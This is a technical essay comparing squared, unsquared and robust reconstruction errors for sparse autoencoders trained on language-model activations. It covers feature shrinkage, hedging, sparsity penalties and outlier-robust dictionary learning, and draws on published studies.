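Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark does create a shortage of dictionary entries, with four features for each one. Base frequencies range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, a factor of 800. Average coefficients range only from 5 to 4, so their squares differ by a factor of 1.6, and differences in p a² come mostly from frequency. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made coefficients vary more from sample to sample, the directions of the dictionary entries matched the true features better in every design. Squared error should have this effect,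 since variance adds to the average of a². But detection got worse, because weak occurrences became hard to tell from interference.

Neither experiment tests size against frequency, and neither varies the error, so the exchange rates in the table are calculations that have yet to be tested directly. A suitable test would plant features like A and B in the same data, give the dictionary too few entries for both, and train the same SAE design under each error.

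### Several entries for one feature

Training can also assign spare entries to a feature that already has some. Michaud and colleagues consider features that occupy several dimensions, such as points on a circle. An SAE can keep adding entries to cover the circle, each active on a shorter arc, and each addition lowers the loss slightly. If this continues for long enough, a common feature of this kind can take up most of the dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was of this kind and all others needed one entry each. A dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

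The error function also affects this trade-off. Suppose training can either remove a remaining error of 0.1 on 10% of tokens or add an entry for a missing feature with p = 0.0001 and a = 10. If those tokens have no other error, the first option reduces average squared error by 0.001 and the second by 0.01, so squared error favors the new feature. The same options reduce average unsquared error by 0.01 and 0.001, so unsquared error favors refining the common feature. With a background error of 1, however, the reductions in unsquared error are about 0.0005 and 0.0009, which favors the new feature again.

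It is unclear how often real SAEs use their entries this way. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres and found that, for higher-dimensional spheres, the loss could keep improving until the SAE had at least 10,000 entries. When they let the distance from the centre vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two entries per dimension. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they found that no large share of entries had near-duplicates. A few dozen entries had a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined more closely, the neighbour was never active. This is evidence against heavy crowding, but only from a few SAEs.

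### Features that overlap or occur together

An existing entry can partly stand in for a missing feature. If its cosine similarity with the feature is q and the encoder activates it at the best level, it removes a fraction q² of the feature's squared length from the error. The squared gain from a dedicated entry then falls to p a²(1 − q²). With a stand-in at q = 0.8, B's gain is 0.09, which puts B below A even under squared error. The stand-in must be this similar to reduce the gain much. At q = 0.2, it reduces B's gain by only 4%.

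When features tend to occur together, a dictionary entry can blend them instead of representing only one, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They considered two features of size 1 at right angles, with the second occurring only alongside the first. The first was present alone on 30% of samples, and both were present on 10%. With a single entry available, the squared error was lowest for a direction between the two features.

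Let θ be the angle by which the entry tilts from the first feature towards the second. The squared error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2/3, so θ is about 17°, and the entry is mostly the first feature with a noticeable part of the second mixed in. In a related training run, the first feature was present alone on 20% of samples and with the second on 5%. For that run, the same calculation predicts that the second feature's share is 0.24 times the first's, and Chanin and colleagues measured about a quarter.

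Under unsquared error, and with no background error, the same case has a different answer. The loss for angles from 0° to 45° is

0.3 sin θ + 0.1(cos θ − sin θ)

which is lowest at θ = 0°. The entry points exactly along the first feature. This resembles the way a median settles on a data point while a mean falls between several. However, the point it settles on need not be a feature. If the first feature is present alone on 10% of samples and both are present on 30%, unsquared error puts the entry at exactly 45°, which merges the two completely. Squared error puts it at 40°.

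The benefit also fades as the background error grows. In the original case, unsquared error tilts the entry by about 2° when s = 0.1 and by about 15° when s = 1, close to the 17° tilt under squared error. Unsquared error would therefore be a poor general remedy for hedging in SAEs that leave substantial error on most tokens.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in language models. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 entries, and trained both the original and the enlarged version on another 250 million. If the old entries contained parts of other features, they should shift once those features get their own entries. On Gemma-2-2B, the old entries shifted more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 entries and below. These SAEs used squared error, so the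 experiment confirms that the blending occurs but doesn't show whether another error would reduce it.

No reconstruction error can detect certain mistakes. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the best solution for a squared-error SAE with at least as many entries as features. In one example, two features with coefficients 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and the SAE assigns them 0.2 and 0. Because the features had already partly cancelled in the network, those values reproduce the activation perfectly. The error vector is therefore zero, and every choice of ρ gives the same loss. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so sparse that two almost never occur together.

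### Training that stops short of the optimum

The gains describe the best possible dictionary, but training may settle on a different one. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) proved that when an autoencoder has one unit per true feature, the gradient of the squared error almost vanishes near the true dictionary. Their experiments suggested a local minimum there. These results show that training would tend to stay near the true dictionary, but not that it would get there from a random start. The proof also assumes that very few features are active in each sample.

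In denser data, training can end far from the true dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Up to about eight features were active at a time, all with coefficients between 1 and 2. None of 200 runs recovered the whole dictionary, nor did any of 3,300 further runs with a more usual training procedure. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in each of the ten settings covered by the 200 runs, on average fewer than 4% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with any learned dictionary entry.

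In most settings, some features occurred only alongside a particular partner, which could also occur alone. For a single such pair, theory predicts that the best dictionary has one entry for the partner and one that merges the two features. No run produced a merged entry. The SAEs used at least 75 active entries per sample on average, more than the number of dimensions, so they could reconstruct the data without matching its features. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Doubling the dictionary to 512 entries raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Changing the reconstruction error would probably do little here, since there is hardly any error left to reweight.

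Training also adjusts the entries for rare features more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove this for squared error with the coefficients held fixed, in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Under plain gradient descent, an isolated entry's direction approaches its best value at a rate proportional to how often the entry is active. Their model has coefficients of 0 or 1. With a coefficient of a, the same calculation gives a rate proportional to p a², which is also the squared gain. The direction of B's entry would therefore approach its best value 2.5 times as fast as A's, and C's would do so 1,000 times more slowly than A's. Close to the optimum, unsquared error divides each rate by the background error, so the ratios stay the same if the background error does not differ between features.

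Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Vafaii and colleagues show that this only partly evens out learning rates. In their analysis, features whose frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000 would still have learning rates at least about 32 times apart. Their method, BeFOND, divides out the frequency instead. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, with one entry available per feature, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the other methods tested. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a repeated search for the best coefficients, so the improvement may not come from the learning rule alone. Still, it offers a way to help features like C that no choice of ρ provides.

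## Unsquared error combined with a sparsity penalty

The gains calculated so far do not include the sparsity penalty. When the objective has an L1 penalty, the error function also sets the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. The usual reason for dropping the square concerns this balance and has little to do with outliers.

### The argument from scale

Suppose the activations at one layer are α times as long as those at another, and the layers are otherwise alike. Multiplying the offsets b and t of a ReLU SAE by α adapts it from the second layer to the first. All its coefficients and error vectors then grow by the same factor, and the loss on a token becomes

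squared: α²r² + αλ(c₁ + … + c_M)

unsquared: α[r + λ(c₁ + … + c_M)]

Scaling the activations by α multiplies the whole unsquared loss by α, so the best SAE for one layer is a scaled copy of the best SAE for the other. With squared error, the error term scales with α² but the penalty scales only with α. The effective penalty is therefore λ/α, so doubling the activations halves it and lets more entries become active. Some training code divides the squared error by the variance of the activations. This overcorrects, because the error term no longer changes with α but the penalty still grows with it.

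This matters when using one λ for a whole model, because activations often grow from layer to layer. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on several layers at once had around 100 active entries per token at some layers and around 10 at others. The post *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* released two sets of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model. Each set used a single λ and followed an Anthropic recipe with squared error. The SAEs got worse in later layers by most measures, and the post suggests growing activations as a possible cause. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes later SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained with unsquared error and λ = 0.1. The table gives the average number of active entries per token for SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, one block per layer.

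| Layer | Squared, 8,192 entries | Squared, 32,768 entries | Unsquared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 45 | 11 | 69 |
| 2 | 62 | 16 | 88 |
| 3 | 175 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 174 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 235 | 44 | 102 |

From layer 1 to layer 5, the number rises about fivefold in one squared set and fourfold in the other, but only by half in the unsquared set. This fits the scale argument, but the comparison is loose because the unsquared SAEs were trained on about 2 billion tokens and the squared ones on about 800 million. The release post also links the high counts in the smaller SAEs to a cluster of entries that are active on very many tokens, which may be an artefact of the training schedule.

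The argument also depends on the penalty being proportional to the coefficients. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-annealing, which replaces the sum of the coefficients with the sum of their p-th powers and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. By the end, doubling the activations would double the unsquared error but raise the penalty by only 15%. A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients, as in JumpReLU, would not rise.

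### One root per batch or one per token

Two different objectives go by the name "root of the error". One takes a single root of the average squared error over a batch:

R = √(average of r²)

Unsquared error takes a root for every token, whereas the batch root takes a single root, R, of the average squared error. The batch root leads to a different SAE from squared error only when there is a sparsity penalty. The gradient of R is the gradient of the average squared error divided by 2R, so at the minimum the SAE satisfies the same condition as one trained with squared error and a penalty coefficient of 2Rλ instead of λ. The batch root therefore adjusts the penalty to the overall level of error, but it weights tokens relative to one another exactly as squared error does.

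Both versions pass the scale test. If the only goal is for λ to carry over between layers, the batch root is enough, and it leaves the weighting of tokens unchanged. The per-token root changes that weighting, which the scale argument does not justify.

The open-source library *dictionary_learning* has used both squared and unsquared error. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) describe its standard training method as minimising the average size of the per-token error, unsquared, plus an L1 penalty. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives the same loss for a single activation. The library probably switched to squared error in version 0.1.0, whose release notes, dated 12 February 2025, include the change "Use the correct standard SAE reconstruction loss". The code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) includes a later copy of the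 library. In that copy, the trainers for standard, p-annealed, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all minimise squared error. The standard trainer still computes the average per-token unsquared error, but only logs it.

The default λ in that copy is 0.1, the same value that *Sparse Feature Circuits* used with unsquared error. The two settings look identical in a configuration file but specify quite different objectives. A reader has to check the code version as well as the hyperparameters to know which objective an SAE from this library was trained on.

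The unsquared error is also used in an optional step called resampling, which gives a new direction to entries that have stopped activating. The trainer copies the new direction from an activation drawn at random, with probability proportional to its unsquared error r. A token with error size 50 is therefore 100 times as likely to supply a direction as one with error size 0.5, whereas drawing in proportion to r² would make it 10,000 times as likely. Resampling can thus give the autoencoder a first chance to learn a feature that no entry responds to.

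### How much each coefficient shrinks

Take a single dictionary entry of length one that points exactly along a feature. On one token the feature has coefficient a, and the rest of the SAE leaves a background error s at right angles to it. If the entry has coefficient c, the loss is

squared: (a − c)² + s² + λc

unsquared: √((a − c)² + s²) + λc

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the amount by which the best coefficient falls short of a:

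squared: a − c = λ/2

unsquared: a − c = λs/√(1 − λ²)

If a is smaller than this cut, the best coefficient is zero. Under squared error the cut is the same on every token. Under unsquared error it is proportional to the token's own background error. (If entries can have other lengths, weighting each coefficient in the penalty by its entry's length, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread does, leads to the same formulas.)

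The table uses λ = 0.4 for squared error and λ = 0.2 for unsquared error, which give nearly equal cuts at s = 1.

| Background error s | Cut, squared | Cut, unsquared | Unsquared coefficient if a = 1 | Unsquared coefficient if a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.96 |

The feature with a = 1 has a coefficient of 0.8 in every row under squared error. With unsquared error, its coefficient stays close to 1 on well-reconstructed tokens but falls to zero on badly reconstructed ones.

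With squared error, an entry's coefficient rises until the inner product of the error vector with the entry falls to λ/2, which is a fixed length. With unsquared error, it rises until their cosine similarity falls to λ, which corresponds to a fixed angle. An entry therefore stays inactive on any token where its cosine similarity with the error left by the other entries is below λ. Since no cosine similarity exceeds 1, a λ of 1 or more keeps every entry inactive on every token. Squared error has no single limit that applies to all activations, because the λ needed to keep every entry inactive depends on their size.

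The penalty also changes how much an entry is worth. On a token where the entry is active, it lowers the loss, penalty included, by

squared: (a − λ/2)²

unsquared: √(a² + s²) − λa − s√(1 − λ²)

Without a penalty, a feature with a = 5 had an unsquared gain per token of 2.07 at a background error of 5 and 0.25 at a background error of 50. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, these gains fall to 1.17 and zero. Under squared error with λ = 0.4, the gain is 23 at both background errors. An L1 penalty thus strengthens the bias of unsquared error toward features on tokens that the SAE already reconstructs well.

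Large features also lose a larger share of their gain to the penalty under unsquared error than under squared error. The rare feature B from the earlier example, with a = 50 and s = 1, loses a fifth of its gain under unsquared error when λ = 0.2. Under squared error with λ = 0.4, it loses less than 1%, because the gain grows with a² while the penalty grows only with a.

Penalising the number of active entries removes the shrinkage, but with unsquared error the threshold for activating an entry still depends on the background error s. If each active entry adds λ to the loss, a feature of size a activates under squared error when a exceeds √λ. Under unsquared error, a must exceed √(λ² + 2λs), which for λ = 0.2 is 0.66 at s = 1 and 2.0 at s = 10. This penalty would therefore still leave small features inactive on badly reconstructed tokens.

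Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage by finding the single factor that best rescales all of an SAE's reconstructions. They warn that rescaling is not always enough, because an SAE trained with an L1 penalty may also have learned worse directions. Under unsquared error, a single factor would also hide large differences in shrinkage between tokens, because it averages over them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* describes another problem with the L1 penalty. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once, often a model before and after fine-tuning. The L1 loss can make a concept that both models represent look as if only the fine-tuned one has it. Crosscoders normally use squared error, so dropping the square does not cause this problem.

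### What a trained encoder can do

These formulas assume that each token gets its own best coefficient. A real encoder applies the same linear map, offset and ReLU to every token and cannot directly compute the background error, so its coefficients may be a compromise between the best values for different tokens.

Suppose half the tokens on which a feature is present have s = 1 and half have s = 10, and the encoder cannot tell the two groups apart. It must then apply the same cut u to both. With unsquared error, the best u makes the average of u/√(u² + s²) equal to λ. For λ = 0.2, this cut is about 0.39, while separate cuts would be 0.2 for s = 1 and 2.04 for s = 10. A feature with a = 1 therefore keeps a coefficient of 0.61 on both kinds of token, whereas separate cuts would have removed it from the tokens with s = 10.

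The compromise lies close to the value for the well-reconstructed tokens, because a small change in c changes the unsquared error more when s is small. How far a trained SAE departs from this compromise depends on the data. If badly reconstructed tokens share a direction, for example because they all come from source code, an encoder row can use that direction to switch its entry off on them. The loss of small features on badly reconstructed tokens is therefore proved for separately optimised coefficients, but is only a prediction for trained SAEs.

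### The square-root lasso

Statisticians have also studied unsquared error with an L1 penalty in regression. The lasso, which predicts observations from many candidate variables, minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty on the variables' coefficients. A good penalty weight λ depends on the amount of noise, which is usually unknown. In *Square-Root Lasso*, Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010) take the square root of the squared error and leave the penalty unchanged. They prove that their method predicts about as accurately as a lasso whose user knows the noise level, without estimating that level or assuming that the noise is normally distributed.

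For one token and a fixed dictionary, an SAE with unsquared error and an L1 penalty has the same objective as the square-root lasso, though the SAE also requires coefficients to be non-negative. The coordinates of the activation are the observations, the dictionary entries are the variables, and the background error is the noise. Each token is a separate regression, so the SAE takes one root per token where the square-root lasso takes one for the whole dataset.

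A rough calculation shows why the right λ doesn't depend on the noise level when the error is unsquared. Suppose the background error has length s and a random direction in d dimensions. Its largest inner product with any of M random entries is about s√(2 ln M/d), which is 0.09s for 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 entries. To keep noise from activating entries with squared error, λ/2 must be above 0.09s, so the right λ differs between tokens. With unsquared error, λ must be a little above 0.09 for every token. The 0.1 in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is of the same order, although the same calculation gives a somewhat higher value for that model's activations, which have only 512 coordinates.

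This is the strongest argument for the per-token root. If what the SAE misses is noise, weak readings on noisy tokens are unreliable, and it is right to raise the threshold there. But much of what an SAE misses may be features with no dictionary entry. A token with many of these has a large background error, and unsquared error then also suppresses small features that the dictionary could have represented correctly. The guarantees of Belloni and colleagues apply to regression on variables chosen in advance, so they do not establish whether an SAE, which learns its dictionary at the same time, will find the right entries.

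### TopK and errors close to zero

TopK has no L1 penalty to balance, so the scale argument no longer applies. Multiplying all activations by α multiplies squared error by α² and unsquared error by α, and neither change moves the minimum. For a single token and a fixed dictionary, the same k entries with the same coefficients minimise both errors, so there is also no difference in shrinkage. The two errors differ only in how much weight they give each token when training adjusts the shared parameters. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* recommends BatchTopK as a good default for *dictionary_learning*, and users who follow that advice no longer have the original reason to drop the square.

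The library's TopK code still depends on scale in one way. It adds a small term that trains long-inactive entries to reconstruct the current error, and divides this term by the variance of that error. When activations are scaled by α, this term stays the same size, while the main squared error grows with α².

Dropping the square can keep gradient descent from settling, with or without a sparsity penalty. The gradient of r has length one however small the error is, and is undefined when the error is zero. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts a single coefficient with a learning rate of 0.01. Under squared error, the steps shrink as the coefficient approaches its target, but under unsquared error they stay at 0.01, so the coefficient eventually jumps back and forth across the target unless the learning rate falls.

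Unsquared error has an advantage when there is a sparsity penalty, because its pull on the coefficient s towards the target a stays constant. That pull is 1 and the penalty's pull against it is λ, so s reaches a for any λ below 1. With squared error, the pull weakens as s approaches a, so s stops short of a at the point where the two pulls are equal.

A common fix for the jumping is to replace r with √(r² + ε²) for a small constant ε. This behaves like a smoothed version of Huber's error with its cutoff near ε. Background error has much the same effect on a single feature, since the error size is √((a − c)² + s²) and s takes the place of ε. SAEs trained on language models usually leave some error on every token, so the jumping is probably a minor problem for them.

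### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train the same SAE design on the same language-model activations under both squared and unsquared error, so the differences derived above are untested on language models, where they matter most.

The work of Karvonen and colleagues comes closest, though their models predict moves in chess and Othello games instead of ordinary text. They chose games because the board state provides known candidate features, such as a knight on f3. One of their scores, coverage, is the F1 score of the dictionary entry that best detects each such property, averaged over the properties. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. Their standard SAEs used unsquared error, while their Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether an entry is active and how strongly, used squared error. Standard SAEs with p-annealing performed about as well as Gated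 ones.

That result suggests that unsquared error does not prevent an SAE from finding good features, at least in these small models. It does not show which error is better, because the architecture changed along with the error, and the benefit of one change could have hidden the harm of the other.

The library's own switch to a different reconstruction loss does not provide a comparison either. The same change altered the decoder's initialization, and the release notes include no measurements of feature quality.

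A controlled comparison would have to match the average number of active entries instead of λ, because λ means something different under each error. With an L1 penalty, the most informative measurement would be the number of active entries on tokens grouped by error size. If the shrinkage formulas carry over to trained encoders, training with unsquared error should produce fewer active entries on the worst-reconstructed tokens, and more on the best, than training with squared error does. Repeating the comparison with TopK would isolate the effect of token weighting, because every token would then have the same number of active entries under both errors.

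## Robust errors and what they discard

Unsquared error is one of the robust errors, which grow more slowly than squared error so that a few badly reconstructed samples can't dominate the fit. Signal-processing researchers built dictionary-learning methods around such errors years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They call samples that follow the general pattern inliers and the rest outliers. They want a dictionary that describes the inliers, but someone interpreting a neural network may care more about the outliers.

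### Robust losses and outlier terms

The smallest change is to replace squared error with Huber's error. *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui, 2014) does this for archetypal analysis, a relative of dictionary learning in which every dictionary entry is a mixture of data points. *Concave Losses for Robust Dictionary Learning* (de Araujo, Hirata and Rakotomamonjy, 2017) allows any loss g(r) of the unsquared error r that never decreases and whose slope never increases. The unsquared error itself, g(r) = r, is the limiting case. Other examples are log(ε + r), which keeps growing but more and more slowly, and the capped loss min(r, ε), which stops growing when r reaches ε.

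Another approach keeps the squared error and adds to each reconstruction a separate vector o, which absorbs what the dictionary cannot explain. A charge on o keeps it at zero for most samples. If the charge is δ times the length of o, the loss for a sample with error vector e is

½‖e − o‖² + δ‖o‖

When the error size r is at most δ, the best o is zero and the loss is r²/2. When r is larger, the best o leaves an error of length δ, and the loss is δ²/2 + δ(r − δ), or δ(r − δ/2). The resulting loss is Huber's error. If the penalty is instead a fixed κ for any nonzero o, the loss is the smaller of r²/2 and κ, which is a capped squared error. Adding an outlier term therefore amounts to choosing a robust loss, except that o also contains the part of the error that the loss discounts.

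Robust PCA uses an outlier term for a whole data matrix. In the usual formulation, which *Robust PCA Study of TEM Images of Gold Nanospheres* (2026) sets out, the data equal L + S. L is a matrix of low rank, meaning that its columns lie in a few dimensions, and S is mostly zeros. The method minimises

‖L‖_* + λ × (sum of the absolute values in S)

where ‖L‖_* is the sum of L's singular values, which favours a low rank. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, replace S with a matrix C that has one column per sample, and charge for the sum of the columns' lengths. Each column of C is the error vector of one sample, so their method minimises unsquared error plus a charge on L.

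### Reweighting, round by round

Most of these losses are awkward to minimise directly, but each can be reduced to a series of weighted squared-error problems. De Araujo and colleagues write the loss as a function F of the squared error u = r². F is concave, so its tangent at the current value u₀ never lies below it:

F(u) ≤ F(u₀) + F′(u₀)(u − u₀)

The right-hand side is a constant plus F′(u₀) times the squared error. It equals the true loss at the current fit and is never smaller elsewhere, so any new fit that lowers it lowers the true loss at least as much. This is majorisation-minimisation, and for dictionary learning it runs as follows:

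1. Give every sample a weight of 1.
2. Fit the dictionary and coefficients to the weighted squared error plus the sparsity penalty, alternating between the two.
3. Compute each sample's error size r and set its new weight to g′(r)/(2r).
4. Return to step 2 until the fit stops changing.

Suppose we fit a single number to ten samples, nine at 0 and one at 10. With equal weights, the best fit is the mean, 1. The error is then 1 for each of the nine samples and 9 for the distant one, so under unsquared error the distant sample gets a ninth of the weight of each of the others. The next two fits are 0.12 and 0.014, approaching the median, 0. After two rounds of reweighting, the distant sample's share of the total weight has fallen from 10% to about 0.1%.

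The table gives the weights under several losses, relative to a sample with r = 0.5.

| Error | r = 0.5 | r = 5 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, δ = 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Unsquared | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| log(1 + r) | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| Capped, min(r, 10) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Unsquared error would give a perfectly reconstructed sample infinite weight. Chen and colleagues' Huber error avoids this with the weight 1/max(r, ε).

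An L1 penalty amplifies the effect. For a sample with weight w, step 2 is equivalent to an ordinary sparse fit with a penalty of λ/w, so a lower weight means more shrinkage. As with unsquared error, the extra shrinkage on badly fitted samples can worsen their fit, which here lowers their next weight further. TopK avoids this loop because it has no L1 penalty.

An SAE needs no separate rounds of reweighting, because the gradient of any loss ρ(r) already contains the same weight, ρ′(r)/r, and each training step recomputes it. Switching an SAE to a robust error would mean changing one line of code.

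### Planted outliers and noisy images

De Araujo and colleagues planted 50 outliers far from two clusters of 250 points each, then counted how many of the 50 worst-reconstructed points were outliers. The count was 47 with the log loss, 27 with unsquared error, and zero with K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning method that uses squared error.

A random choice of 50 points would include four or five outliers, so K-SVD reconstructed the outliers better than it did many ordinary points, probably by using part of its dictionary to represent them. That is a failure if the outliers are contamination, but if they are a small group that someone hoped to discover, K-SVD may have done best of the three.

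In a harder test, De Araujo and colleagues generated samples in 32 dimensions from a known dictionary and made 10% of them outliers. The outliers were harder to detect when the learned dictionary had more entries than dimensions. With a weak sparsity penalty, such a dictionary can reconstruct almost anything, so outliers have small errors and keep their weight. To address this, they first fit small batches of entries, each with fewer entries than dimensions, and started the main fit from the resulting weights. This helped when the dictionary had well over 32 entries. SAEs often have many times more entries than dimensions, so a robust error could discount outliers only if the limit on active entries prevented the SAE from reconstructing them well.

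These tests measure how well the method detects outliers rather than how closely the learned entries match the true ones, so the evidence that robust errors improve the dictionary itself is indirect. In one such test, de Araujo and colleagues used 200-entry dictionaries to classify photographs of faces. With the log loss and the special starting weights, accuracy was 85.8% for gender and 96.9% for ethnicity, compared with 81.9% and 96.2% for K-SVD.

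Ramamurthy, Aravkin and Thiagarajan (2014), in *Beyond L2-Loss Functions for Learning Sparse Models*, tested Huber's error on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They corrupted 1% to 15% of the pixels, cut each image into 8-by-8-pixel patches, and learned one dictionary with squared error and another with Huber's. They compared the reconstructions with the clean image, without any separate denoising step. Huber's error gave better reconstructions, judged by eye and by signal-to-noise ratio. The squared-error dictionary tended to spread the noise through its patterns.

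They also tried to correct noisy keywords for 500 test images, using 4,500 training images and a vocabulary of 260 keywords. The method reconstructs an image's visual features and its keywords from the same coefficients. At every noise level from 1% to 25%, using Huber's error for the keywords and squared error for the visual features left fewer wrong keywords than using squared error for both.

### How much contamination squared error withstands

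Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, proved that squared error with an L1 penalty can tolerate some outliers without any change to the loss. In their model, inliers are sparse combinations of M true dictionary entries plus a little noise, and outliers can be anything. If the true entries overlap little and there are enough inliers, the objective very probably has a local minimum within a distance η of the true dictionary. This remains true after adding outliers, provided that

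(summed squared length of the outliers) / (summed squared length of the inliers' coefficients) ≤ η²/(4M)

Here η² is the sum of the squared distances between the true and learned entries. The full condition subtracts terms for overlap between entries and for limited data, so this is its least strict form.

The guaranteed tolerance for outliers is very small. For 256 entries at right angles, with four active per sample and equal coefficients, the theorem covers values of η up to about 0.036. At η = 0.03, outliers can account for at most about 9 in 10 million of the total squared length. If each outlier is ten times as long as an inlier, that allows roughly one outlier per 100 million samples.

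This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so squared error may withstand far more. Gribonval and colleagues prove a second bound for dictionaries that span the whole space. It limits the outliers' summed length instead of their summed squared length, and it need not tighten as η shrinks. Roughly, such a dictionary can reconstruct even an outlier if enough entries are active. The outlier then adds to the training loss mostly through the L1 penalty, which grows only in proportion to the outlier's length. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active entries, so it may lack this protection.

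Neither bound shows that training will reach the local minimum near the true dictionary. In the planted test above, outliers made up 9% of the data, far more than either bound allows.

### Whole vectors or single coordinates

Xu and colleagues' Outlier Pursuit measures the length of each sample's whole error vector. The usual form of robust PCA instead sums the absolute error in each coordinate, and Ramamurthy and colleagues also apply Huber's error to each coordinate separately. Which approach is better depends on how the corruption is distributed.

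With 15% of pixels corrupted, a patch of 64 pixels has a 3-in-100,000 chance of being clean. Training with a whole-vector error therefore has almost no clean patches to favour, while training with a coordinate-wise error can discount the corrupted pixels and learn from the rest. If some samples are wrong in every coordinate, the coordinate-wise outlier term is no longer sparse, and Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier algorithms then fail.

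Rotating the axes can change a coordinate-wise absolute error but not the whole-vector error. In 2,304 dimensions, the absolute values of an error of length 50 sum to 50 if the error is confined to one coordinate, but to about 1,900 if it points in a random direction. Squared error doesn't depend on direction, because the squares of the coordinates sum to the squared length of the whole vector.

Rotation matters because a feature can point in any direction and need not line up with the coordinates. A coordinate-wise error would favour dictionaries that leave errors in a few coordinates, so a feature concentrated in a few coordinates would be less likely to get a dictionary entry than an equally strong feature spread over many.

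Massive activations are concentrated in just this way. Suppose that an SAE misses one coordinate of a token by 1,000, and that the error over all the other coordinates has length 10. These are the pulls on the reconstruction, compared with a token that has only the ordinary error:

| Error | Pull from the massive coordinate | Pull from the other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 100 times that of the ordinary error | Unchanged |
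| Unsquared, whole vector | About 1, nearly the whole pull | Reduced to a hundredth |
| Absolute, by coordinate | Same as any other coordinate | Unchanged |

When a token has a massive value in one coordinate, the whole-vector error downweights all the token's other coordinates too, until the dictionary learns to reconstruct that value. The coordinate-wise error downweights only the massive value. This is an argument for the coordinate-wise error, despite its dependence on the axes, if an interpreter wants the ordinary features on such tokens and not the massive values.

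A third option is to separate out the coordinates with extreme values in advance. *D-com* (2025), which compresses language-model activations, decomposes these coordinates separately because a few extreme values can change the directions recovered under squared error. The method keeps the extreme values, so treating them as outliers discards nothing.

### Contamination or signal

Xu and colleagues list sensor failures, malicious tampering, and data that do not fit the assumed model among the causes of outliers. In language-model activations, nearly all outliers are of the last kind, because the SAE receives the activations the network computed, with no sensor in between. Calling an activation an outlier means only that the current dictionary reconstructs it badly.

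A robust loss depends only on the error size r, so a token from a garbled document and a token with a rare, real feature get the same weight if both have r = 50. This is why every robust error in the earlier example moved the entry from the rare, large feature B to the common, small feature A.

Losses that level off can also keep B out of a dictionary that has room for it. Under Welsch's loss with c = 2, a sample with error size r has weight exp(−r²/4). While B has no entry, its tokens have an error size of about 50 and a weight of about e⁻⁶²⁵, so they contribute effectively nothing to training, even though giving B a spare entry would lower the loss. If B already has an entry, its tokens have an error size of about 1 and a weight of about 0.78, so they help keep the entry in place.

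Training can end in different states among these, depending on where it starts. An SAE that begins with squared error and switches later could learn B first and keep it. Resampling could also introduce B, because it points unused entries at badly reconstructed activations. These are predictions from the gradients, and nobody seems to have tested them on an SAE.

The theory of robust PCA has a matching limit. Outlier Pursuit provably recovers the inliers' subspace and identifies the outliers if no direction in the subspace depends on too few samples. Xu and colleagues express this with an incoherence parameter μ and require that

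γ/(1 − γ) ≤ (9/121)/(μ × rank)

where γ is the share of outliers and rank is the number of dimensions in the subspace. If one of those dimensions is a feature present on a share p of samples, independent of the others and always equally strong, then μ × rank is at least 1/p. The guarantee therefore allows outliers amounting to at most about 7% of the samples that contain the feature. B is present on 100 tokens in a million, so the guarantee tolerates only seven outliers in that million. With more, the method may still work, but the theorem no longer ensures that it keeps B and rejects the outliers.

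Even this guarantee does not apply to SAEs. It assumes that inliers occupy a small part of the space, but activations built from more features than dimensions can fill all of it.

### Keeping what the loss rejects

A robust method can discount a sample without losing it. *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), a review of these methods, describes classifying whole data vectors as outliers and throwing them away, but the methods also identify which vectors those are. Xu and colleagues consider that identification valuable in itself, for instance in bioinformatics and finance. An interpretability researcher could train an SAE with a robust error, save the badly reconstructed tokens with their surrounding text, and study them separately.

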